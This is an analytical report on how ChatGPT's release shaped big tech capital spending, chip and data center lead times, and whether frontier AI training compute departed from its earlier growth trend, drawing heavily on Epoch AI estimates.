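ChatGPT's release is the best starting date for measuring the whole response. The investment in OpenAI was probably in part a reaction to ChatGPT, so counting from the investment would miss the start of the response. GPT-4's release is too late for Microsoft, which had mentioned AI in its capex forecast seven weeks earlier. It is a more plausible trigger for the slower companies, since a manager at Google or Meta who approved a larger budget in the autumn of 2023 had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

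The choice doesn't change the order in which the companies moved. It changes each lag by at most three and a half months, which is a large difference for Microsoft but a small one for AWS. The decision lag was roughly five to seven months for Microsoft, the company closest to OpenAI, and ten to thirteen months for its large rivals.

Microsoft's lag may not measure how long the company took to decide. GPT-4 was already trained when ChatGPT came out, and as OpenAI's partner, Microsoft could have learned how good GPT-4 was well before the public did. By February 2023 it had launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, and work on this very likely began before ChatGPT's release. If Microsoft was reacting to what it had seen in private, its lag was longer than the table shows, and ChatGPT's success confirmed a plan that already existed.

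### The evidence that ChatGPT was the cause

Microsoft's early move is still evidence of ChatGPT's influence, partly because serving ChatGPT's users took computing power. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in April 2023 to think of OpenAI as a customer that used Azure to serve its own customers. Growth in ChatGPT use therefore increased the load on Microsoft's chips, regardless of what its managers thought about the future of AI.

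Other companies were also starting to buy access to OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft had more than 2,500 customers for this service in April 2023, ten times as many as a quarter earlier. Google, Meta and Amazon could not see this demand as directly, so it makes sense that they took longer to react.

Executives said they were spending more because of AI, but such statements alone are weak evidence. Investors in 2023 liked to hear about AI, and Amazon talked about it while cutting AWS's capex. Specific capex forecasts were more reliable. Microsoft's forecasts of April and July 2023, Amazon's of early 2024 and Google's promise of "notably larger" capex for 2024 all came before actual increases.

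Executives were mostly describing demand they expected in the future. In the spring of 2023, AI services contributed only about one percentage point of Azure's 27% growth. Microsoft was increasing its spending well before the revenue could justify it, which suggests that ChatGPT raised investment mainly by changing managers' expectations for the next few years.

Before ChatGPT became popular, observers expected spending to fall. CXOToday's *Data Center Capex Set to Drop in 2023* predicted that the four largest cloud companies would spend the year filling the capacity they had just built. Spending rose instead, so there must have been some new cause, and AI is by far the most likely one. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth in capex and in new capacity had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. His observation is only about timing, though, and would fit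 anything else that happened in the same months equally well.

### Rival explanations

Microsoft's earlier commitments to OpenAI are the strongest alternative to ChatGPT as an explanation for the first increase. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in January 2023 that the partnership had begun three and a half years earlier and that Microsoft had been building supercomputers for training AI for about that long. Training compute was also growing quickly before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's next models would have needed larger machines anyway.

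The problem with this explanation is that the partnership had existed for years without visibly changing Microsoft's capex, which stayed at about 13% to 14% of revenue until 2023. Platformonomics' estimate of $9 billion in extra AI spending in 2023, about 70% of Microsoft's capex increase that year, is therefore a fair upper limit on how much the commitments can explain.

Microsoft accounted for only 35% of the four companies' $257 billion increase in annual capex between 2022 and 2025 (own calculation). Even if Microsoft would have spent all of its share without ChatGPT, the other three companies accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Some of their increase might still be an indirect effect of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, since Google and Amazon were competing with both companies.

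Meta was already buying GPUs in 2022 for its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees. Better recommendations bring in more advertising revenue, so Meta would probably have kept buying AI chips even if ChatGPT had never existed.

Recommendation systems can't explain much of the four companies' total increase in capex. Meta's capex rose by about $13 billion in 2022, but Nvidia's compute revenue from all its customers that year was $11.3 billion, so much of Meta's increase must have gone to things other than Nvidia's compute products. Meta's capex then fell in 2023. From 2022 to 2025 it rose by about $40 billion overall, or 16% of the four companies' increase, and recommendation systems could account for at most that much even if Meta had bought nothing for chatbots.

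The H100's release is an alternative to ChatGPT as an explanation for the surge, but it explains chip sales better than capex. Nvidia was shipping the H100 before ChatGPT came out, and by January 2023 it was bringing in much more revenue than the older A100, according to Epoch AI. Companies often buy more when a much better chip appears, so some of the increase in Nvidia's 2023 sales would have happened without ChatGPT.

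Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2023 was only 14% higher than a year earlier, even though the H100 had been its leading AI product for months. Revenue didn't jump until the next quarter. This delay is only weak evidence against the H100 as the cause, because limited supply could also explain it.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, gives a rough idea of how much the H100's launch raised spending in 2023. Blackwell took over most of Nvidia's AI sales in the first half of 2025, and worldwide spending on AI chips rose 56% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. The same percentage increase in 2023 would have raised quarterly spending from $3.8 billion to about $5.9 billion, but it reached $15.5 billion. On that basis, the launch explains just under a fifth of the rise during 2023 (own calculation). This estimate is probably too high, because the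 AI boom was also pushing up sales in 2025, although chip shortages may have held back the increase that year.

A pause after the pandemic could also produce the pattern seen at AWS and Meta. Companies had built quickly while people were at home, then paused to fill the new capacity, and would have had to resume building eventually. Microsoft's earnings calls support this account. In October 2022 it was helping customers cut wasteful use of the cloud, and in July 2023 Nadella expected this round of cuts to fade over the next couple of quarters. Hood said on the same call that the increase in capex was "quite broad". It included buildings, networking equipment and ordinary processors as well as GPUs, partly because Microsoft had been slow to add capacity for normal cloud work over the previous year.

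This is not the main explanation, because spending rose far above its old share of revenue instead of returning to it. Microsoft's capex was 39% of its revenue in 2025. At the old share of 14%, it would have spent about $42 billion instead of $118 billion, so normal growth accounts for about a sixth of its increase since 2022. AWS spent over 75% of its revenue on infrastructure in 2025, up from about 35% before, and normal growth accounts for at most a quarter of its increase (own calculations). If anything, both estimates are too high, because revenue in 2025 included sales of AI services that might not have existed without the surge.

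Google's 2022 capex was roughly $17 billion below what Platformonomics expected. If the server renewal Google postponed was worth that much, it accounts for about 28% of the $60 billion increase in the company's capex between 2022 and 2025 (own calculation).

Most of the increase was therefore spending on AI. It is harder to judge how much of that spending was because of ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would presumably still have come out in March 2023, and it could have started the same race a few months later than ChatGPT did. But it might have attracted much less attention if the public had not already been using a chatbot. The case for ChatGPT's influence is strongest for the orders of 2023, when companies changed their plans within months and had little AI revenue to go on. By 2025 they were reacting to their own customers and to several newer generations of models. ChatGPT may have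 started that chain of events, but it would be a mistake to credit it with the whole $257 billion.

### Microsoft's slowdown in late 2024

Microsoft's spending did not keep accelerating through 2024, which suggests that companies did not simply spend more whenever AI was in the news. In the middle of that year, though, Microsoft was short of data center capacity and was signing up outside suppliers. Its capex for the April to June quarter reached a record $19 billion, up 35% from the previous quarter, GeekWire reported. Investors were disappointed by Azure's growth, and the shares fell.

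A few months later, Microsoft slowed some of its data center construction and abandoned leases for gigawatts of capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Microsoft also told investors that its capex would grow more slowly, then reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald, who calls the episode "The Big Pause", admits that he doesn't know what Hood saw that led to it.

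Bad news about AI does not seem to explain Microsoft's slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled investors in January 2025, but Microsoft had already started to slow down. According to Fortune (2025), Nadella argued that DeepSeek was good for Microsoft and said that the company had added more data center capacity in the past year than in any other. Google and Meta had access to the same news, yet they increased their capex faster in 2025 than in 2024.

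A better explanation than a general loss of faith in AI is that Microsoft had become less sure who would use the buildings. It was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time so that OpenAI could buy computing from other companies. A data center planned for one enormous customer is a much riskier investment if that customer can leave. The timing is the only direct evidence for this explanation.

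The slowdown barely shows in Microsoft's quarterly capex, which rose from about $20 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to about $22 billion in the fourth (own calculations) while the company was dropping leases. Projects already under way presumably kept spending up. The effect may have appeared the next year, when Microsoft's capex growth fell from 83% to 56% while the other three companies' combined capex grew 70%. If Microsoft had matched their growth, it would have spent about $10 billion more in 2025. This is only a rough measure of the slowdown's effect, since Microsoft had started earlier than the others and its growth might have slowed anyway.

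By July 2025 Microsoft was forecasting record spending of $30 billion for a single quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to spend record $30 billion this quarter* (2025). Azure's annual sales had passed $75 billion, and Microsoft's shares rose 9%. The company ended up spending about $35 billion that quarter, 74% more than a year earlier. It still expected to be short of capacity until at least the end of its fiscal year in June 2026, according to Quartz.

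OpenAI was again part of the reason. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that new customer commitments to Microsoft rose 112% in that quarter, and that a substantial part came from OpenAI. This did not yet include a further $250 billion that OpenAI had agreed to spend on Azure. Microsoft was now building to meet signed contracts, whereas in early 2023 it was spending on demand it hoped for.

Microsoft's filings also show roughly what the money bought. Epoch AI finds that in the second half of 2025 Microsoft added $68 billion of physical assets beyond what it needed to replace old ones, nearly as much as in all of the previous year. Servers, chips and other computing equipment made up 57% of this, and buildings 39%. The filings don't show how much was for AI. Hood gave a similar split for the July–September quarter: about half of capex went to processors and replacement equipment, and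 the rest to assets that would last 15 years or more.

Epoch AI's figures also suggest that Microsoft was mainly expanding rather than replacing worn-out machines. They imply that it retired about $13 billion of equipment in those six months, against capex of about $65 billion on Epoch AI's measure. If it replaced that equipment at the original price, replacement took up about a fifth of its spending (own calculation) and the rest went to expansion.

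In July 2026, Microsoft lowered its expected capex for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, but its plans had hardly changed, so this was not a second slowdown. CFO Dive reported that, because of an accounting change, more of Microsoft's future data center leases would count as operating leases, which are not included in capex. On the old basis, Microsoft still expected to spend about 61% more than in 2025 (own calculation).

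## How long money took to become trained models

The spending decisions of 2023 could not affect any model until companies had made the chips, housed and powered them, and finished a training run. xAI built a new cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1, to train Grok 3, and released the model in February 2025, between 26 and 27 months after ChatGPT. Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, only 12 months after ChatGPT because it already had the chips.

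### The stages

In this table, the times for ordering chips and building data centers come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The start-up time comes from NVIDIA (2024), and the length of GPT-4's run comes from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites leaked data. The installation time is an assumption Epoch AI uses, and we calculated the release times ourselves.

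| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordering chips and receiving them | about 6 months |
| Installing chips after their sale | about 3 months |
| Building a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | usually 1 to 2 years |
| From the first rack of servers to the start of training | 19 days at Colossus 1 |
| Main training run | 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 |
| Tuning, testing and release | about 6 weeks for Grok 3, 7 months for GPT-4 |

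Adding up the rows would overstate the delay, because some stages overlap. A company can order chips while the building goes up, and it can start training on the first servers while the rest are still arriving.

The wait for chips covers several steps. A factory makes the processor, and advanced packaging then joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Other companies build the finished parts into servers and ship them. Epoch AI notes that Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 A100s. Analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s. These figures run from order to delivery, so they include packaging, memory and shipment.

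It takes much longer to raise the number of chips that factories can make. New equipment for an existing chip plant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole upgrade takes about two years. A new plant takes four to five years.

The delay also grows with the size of the project. A developer who needs less than about $30 million of computing can rent it almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale beyond that adds about a year, though it considers four months plausible. Either way, money spent on the very large sites of 2025 should take longer to produce a model than money spent in 2023.

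### Chips sold and chips running

Most counts of AI chips, including Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, record sales, which exceed the chips being put into use by the widest margin when sales are growing fastest. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew at a rate of roughly 6x a year in 2023, before slowing to about 2.5x a year. If installation takes three months, buyers switched on about 36% less computing power in a typical quarter of 2023 than they bought in that quarter. At the slower growth rate, the difference is about 20% (own calculations).

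Older chips also remain in use, so a new generation takes time to dominate total computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI clusters. The H100 didn't account for more than half of the computing power in this dataset until July 2024, although Nvidia had been shipping it since October 2022. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the month is approximate. But developers began training mainly on H100s well after early 2023, when the chip already dominated Nvidia's AI sales.

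### Which stage held up the largest runs

In 2023 the bottleneck was the supply of chips. Buyers waited months for H100s even as sales multiplied, and Amazon had trouble getting as many as it wanted. The tightest step was probably packaging. In September, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, said it was short of packaging capacity rather than processors, and he expected the shortage to last about a year and a half.

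Memory was also scarce. In May 2024 SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had sold all of its output for 2024 and nearly all for 2025. These sales don't show that memory was the bottleneck, because a supplier can sell out in advance and still deliver everything its customers need.

In 2024, power and buildings became the main limit on the largest clusters. Microsoft was short of data center capacity in mid-2024, and xAI had its chips in place in Memphis long before it had a full grid connection. The evidence is more mixed than for 2023, because TSMC forecast that the packaging shortage would last into early 2025. A company with plenty of powered buildings could still have been waiting for chips.

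In 2025, the size of a training run was limited by how many chips already in operation a developer could spare for it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. He estimated that matching the earlier growth from one GPT model to the next would have required a run using around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments.

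Few sites could hold such a large training run, and splitting it between sites would have made training less efficient. New data centers would solve this problem, so the timing again depended on how quickly they could be built. But OpenAI also had the cheaper option of using more computing to improve models after their main training run. The absence of a giant run in 2025 was therefore partly a choice.

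### New construction: Colossus 1 and Grok 3

Elon Musk wrote on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought its cluster of 100,000 H100s online that weekend. Fortune (2024) quotes his claim that the work took 122 days "from start to finish", which would put the start in early May 2024. xAI raised $6 billion that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches ‘Colossus’ AI training system with 100,000 Nvidia chips* (2024).

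That was probably enough to pay for the chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion after xAI had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips, so the first 100,000 would have cost around $3.5 billion (own calculation). xAI probably arranged to buy the chips before it had raised the money, because a company ordering 100,000 H100s in May could not have counted on receiving them all by the end of August.

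The completion date is less certain than Musk's post suggests. BigDATAwire (2025) reports that xAI first activated the cluster in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. These dates are compatible if xAI switched it on in stages.

In September, industry experts doubted that xAI had enough electricity or the networking skill to run all 100,000 chips at once. But later that month Semafor's *Elon Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone with Nvidia chips* called Colossus the most powerful known computer. September is therefore a reasonable date for the full cluster, give or take perhaps a month.

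At the start of January 2025, Musk announced that xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 (its main training run) with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* infers from the timing that xAI used Colossus. The table breaks down the time from ChatGPT to Grok 3 (own calculations).

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to xAI's founding | November 2022 to mid-2023 | 7 |
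| xAI's founding to the start of work in Memphis | Mid-2023 to May 2024 | 10 |
| Building and filling the site | May to September 2024 | 4 |
| Pretraining Grok 3 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 4 |
| Tuning and release | January to February 2025 | 1.5 |

About 17 of the 26 months had passed before work on the site began. xAI was a new company, and it spent part of that time trying to arrange training with Oracle's cloud business before deciding to buy its own chips. It had a finished model less than ten months after it started building. With a typical construction time of one to two years, Grok 3 would have been released between October 2025 and October 2026 (own calculation).

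xAI saved time partly by using a disused factory, so Colossus 1 was not entirely new construction. It saved more by not waiting for the grid. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty ‘Colossus’*, reported in January that xAI was running temporary generators. The local utility still had to schedule construction of the substation that would supply the first 150 megawatts xAI had requested, and it was still reviewing a request for another 150.

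Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its full 200,000 chips, which implies about 150 megawatts for the first 100,000 (own calculation). BigDATAwire reported that the substation was supplying 150 megawatts by May 2025. If xAI had waited for it, the full 100,000-chip cluster might have started training about three months after xAI released Grok 3.

xAI repeated much of this at its next site, Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August it had installed enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2*. Epoch AI still shows no computing capacity there on 8 September, and then about 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October, a little over seven months after the purchase. Since xAI managed this twice, the speed of Colossus 1 wasn't a fluke, but it remains unusual.

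The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, is more typical. Construction began there in 2024, and Epoch AI first counts chips running in September 2025. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from construction to operation at the largest sites ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

### Reallocation: Gemini Ultra

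Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to the public the following February. Any data center that Google began after ChatGPT's release would probably not have been ready in time to train it, and newly ordered chips would also have come too late. If Google had ordered chips in December 2022 and received them six months later, they would have been running by about September 2023. A training run as long as GPT-4's would then have ended in December, leaving no time for tuning and testing before the announcement. Google had also said in May 2023 that Gemini was already in training.

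The choice of chip also suggests that Google trained Gemini Ultra on existing equipment. According to its Gemini technical report, the company used a large fleet of TPU v4s in several data centers. The TPU v4 is an AI chip that Google designed and introduced in 2021, and Pilz and colleagues list it among the chips in large AI clusters by 2023. Google's capex also fell in early 2023, which would be surprising if the company had been rushing to buy hardware.

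Google therefore trained Gemini Ultra almost entirely on chips that it owned or had ordered before ChatGPT came out. The exact share can't be calculated, because some TPU v4s may have arrived during the run. Epoch AI points out that a developer can, with engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way. But any late additions must have been small compared with the existing fleet, because there was so little time to make and install them.

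It is harder to say whether ChatGPT caused Google to use those chips this way. Google had trained large language models for years and would presumably have trained another in 2023. ChatGPT may have led Google to start sooner or make the training run larger, but the dates show only that it had time to do so.

Companies can't keep reallocating existing computing power to training indefinitely. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's entire fleet was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, or roughly the size of Colossus 1 nine months later. To use that much computing power for a single run, OpenAI would have had to stop serving ChatGPT and halt its other research. Its fleet grew to about 386,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, when a run on the scale of Colossus 1 would have needed only a small part of it.

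### Larger sites and longer runs

The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 count. The table shows each site that set a new record and its capacity in H100-equivalents.

| Date | Data center | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
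| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

This looks faster than the earlier trend, but the record sizes don't establish that growth sped up after the surge in spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and early 2025, or 2.7x for clusters that companies owned. Epoch AI has few data points and estimates most of them from satellite images, permits and public statements. When it varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, a range that includes both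 earlier rates. The studies also measure different things, since Pilz and colleagues tracked the ten largest clusters and Epoch AI tracks only the largest site.

A large data center may not serve as one training cluster, because its owner can split the chips between several models or use them to answer users. The largest data center's capacity can also stop growing for a long time while larger sites are built. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027.

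Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. At that rate, a run takes about twice as long after two years, which doubles the compute a developer gets from the same chips but also delays the finished model. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This trend began before ChatGPT, so the new money can't account for all of the compute gained from longer runs.

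Training runs can't keep getting longer like this. Chips and training methods improve during a long run, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, developers will need more chips.

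If training time kept growing 1.4x a year and a single model always used the entire largest site, the largest possible training run would grow about 4.6x a year (own calculation).

### Avoiding two errors in the dates

Announcements came before new capacity was ready, but many timelines use the announcement date as the date it arrived. When xAI announced plans in December 2024 to expand the Memphis site to a million GPUs, the grid could not yet supply the first 150 megawatts. When a developer announced that it had "topped off" the eighth building in Abilene, workers had put up only the frame, as The Information pointed out, and had yet to install the chips.

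A better way to date a data center is by the first sign that it is drawing power. Epoch AI looks for this in official documents and in satellite images of finished buildings with cooling and power equipment. Where it knows only when the roof was finished, it adds 150 days to fit out the interior and install the servers, and it waits longer if the cooling or power equipment is missing. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power and others when its computing clusters come online, so the term needs checking too.

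The best date to use for a model is the end of its main training run, if the developer has disclosed it. The delay between that date and the model's announcement or release varies. It was seven months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Grok 3, a difference large enough to change the order of two models on a chart.

The opposite error is to look for an effect before one was physically possible. Most data centers take at least a year to build, so the lack of unusually large models in early 2024 does not show that the rise in capex in late 2023 made no difference. An analyst can avoid this error by working out the earliest date an effect could appear for each way of getting chips before looking at the models.

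### The earliest possible dates

These dates assume the shorter times given above, about three months for a training run and six weeks for tuning and release. The estimate for reallocation starts from ChatGPT's release. The estimate for new chips in existing buildings starts from the second quarter of 2023, when worldwide chip spending doubled, and adds three months for installation. The estimate for new construction starts from July 2023, when Microsoft's capex rose above its earlier trend, and adds a year for building and 19 days for start-up. All the dates are this report's own calculations.

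| Source of computing power | Earliest release of a model | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reallocation of existing chips | April 2023 | 5 |
| New chips in existing buildings | January 2024 | 13 |
| New data centers | December 2024 | 24 |

These dates are lower limits, and most projects would finish later. Gemini Ultra came eight months after the earliest date for reallocation, and a data center that took two years to build would not have produced a model until December 2025. To beat the date for new data centers, a company would have had to build as fast as xAI did in Memphis and start months earlier, when H100s were hardest to get.

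Judging by when data centers were completed, new construction could first have affected frontier training compute in models released around the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI starts its trend in August 2024 because it thinks the investment boom began to deliver finished data centers then. Three or four months of training in one of them, followed by six weeks of tuning, would put a model's release between late December 2024 and February 2025. Grok 3 came out at the end of that period.

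## Whether frontier training compute left its earlier trend

The compute of the largest known training run grew about 4.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 3.9x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. On these figures, the largest runs did not grow faster after ChatGPT. But an acceleration that began in 2025 would barely show in the data, because Grok 4 came out only about half a year after a new data center could first have produced a model, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026.

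### Choosing the earlier trend

Estimates of the earlier growth rate run from about 2x to almost 10x a year, depending on which models and years they cover. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis has the most useful set of estimates. A model is "notable" in that analysis if it has many citations, a record result on a recognized test, historical importance or wide use.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Confidence interval |
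|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at release | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

The 4.2x rate is the best baseline for frontier runs. The 5.3x rate covers the same kind of model, but it averages fast growth before 2018 with slower growth afterward, so continued growth at the post-2018 rate would look like a slowdown by comparison. The 9.5x rate is high because language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After they caught up around 2020, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

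Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go, out of its 4.2x estimate because most of their training compute went into simulating games. With both included, the rate since 2018 is 3.3x. Growth of 3.9x since GPT-4 is therefore a slight slowdown if the two programs are excluded and a slight acceleration if they are included.

All these rates include some models released after ChatGPT, because the data run to May 2024. Epoch AI's paper of February 2022, which predates ChatGPT, found that the training compute of large-scale models grew only 2.3x a year from 2016 to 2022 (95% confidence interval 1.6x to 3.0x). If compute had grown at that rate from GPT-3 onward, a model released when GPT-4 was would have used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 used more than six times as much (own calculation).

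An analyst who had chosen the 2.3x rate in advance would therefore have found a large acceleration. ChatGPT could not have caused it, because GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT came out. The 2.3x rate was probably also too low. It was based on a definition of large-scale models that Epoch AI later replaced, partly because outliers and models with little compute affected the results too much.

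### Epoch AI's tests for a break

Epoch AI fitted four curves to the training compute data. A simple exponential has one growth factor throughout, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A kinked exponential lets the growth factor change once, without a jump in compute. A discontinuous exponential also allows a jump at the break. In a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises continuously.

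A line with a break in it always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a closer fit doesn't show that the break is real. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, corrects for this with a penalty for complexity:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting curve, k is the number of fitted quantities, and n is the number of AI models in the data. Lower scores are better. Each extra fitted quantity adds ln n to the score, which is about 5.8 points for 333 notable models. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of more than 10 points is strong evidence for the curve with the lower score. The scores below can be compared only within a row.

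| Data | Simple | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 |
| Ten largest | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo programs | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |
| Notable language models | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 693.3 |
| Ten largest language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 |

For notable models, the simple exponential scored best, but not by much. When Epoch AI repeated the test on 1,000 random resamples of the data, the kinked curve scored better than the simple one in 42% of them. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

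The result for the ten largest models was much clearer. Both curves with a break scored at least 19 points better than the simple exponential and beat it in every resample. The break was a slowdown around 2018, well before ChatGPT. In 2023, the researcher Andrew Lohn had found a similar slowdown using a different definition of the frontier. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale them up quickly, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which made growth harder.

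These tests could easily have missed a change after ChatGPT. Each curve allows only one break, and in the frontier data that break was the 2018 slowdown. A smaller acceleration in 2023 would only have raised the average growth rate after 2018. Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of a break, which ruled out breaks near the end of the data. It separately calculated a rate of 4.4x a year for notable models released since February 2022, but the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is too wide to be useful.

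Searching for breaks in a trend can mislead. For notable language models, the best discontinuous curve breaks in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the match is almost certainly a coincidence. The 90% interval for the break date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, and the curve scored 12 points worse than the simple exponential. After the break, the curve grows 71x a year, with a 90% interval from about 4x to almost 10,000x.

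Epoch AI also checked whether Gemini Ultra was an unusual jump for Google. A curve with a jump scored about 34 points better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), but it was worse at predicting models left out of the fit. The jump in that curve came in January 2018, almost six years before Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI concluded that Gemini Ultra's training compute was consistent with Google's earlier growth of about 5x a year. If ChatGPT pushed Google to make the run larger, the effect was too small to distinguish from that trend.

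### The largest runs since GPT-3

The table extends the series to July 2025, using estimates from Epoch AI's model database and its separate list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It includes PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, because PaLM's training compute was close to the record just before GPT-4. Where the two sources disagree, the table gives both figures.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
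|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 or 4.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The lower figure for Grok 3 is probably the newer one, since the list with the higher figure doesn't include Grok 4. Two rough checks are consistent with either figure. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Musk's claim that Grok 3 used ten times as much compute implies about 3 × 10^26. If xAI ran 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed for the four months between completing its cluster and finishing the run, it would have used about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation).

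The two figures for GPT-4.5 differ by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI got the lower one by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knew. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would also underestimate the compute of any model that performed poorly for its size, and Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

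The higher figure fits GPT-4.5's likely cost better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training run, about two-fifths of Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4. If the price per operation was similar for both models, GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation).

Grok 4 matters most because it is the last point in the series. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, or 200,000 chips for about 51 days. Epoch scaled up its estimate for Grok 3 using xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If the Grok 3 estimate is wrong, the one for Grok 4 is probably wrong in the same direction.

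The published total of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP may also be too high, given the number of chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format developers usually use for training. To reach the published total in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have to average about 56% of that speed. At a more ordinary 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 would be 3.4x a year instead of 3.9x (own calculations).

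### How the endpoints change the growth rate

The same few models can support very different stories. These rates are own calculations from the release dates and the compute estimates above.

| Start | End | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | PaLM | 3.1x |
| PaLM | GPT-4 | 9.6x |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | 3.3x |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok 3 | 5.0x or 6.3x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 4.3x or 4.9x |
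| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 3.9x |
| PaLM | Grok 4 | 5.1x |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 4.2x |

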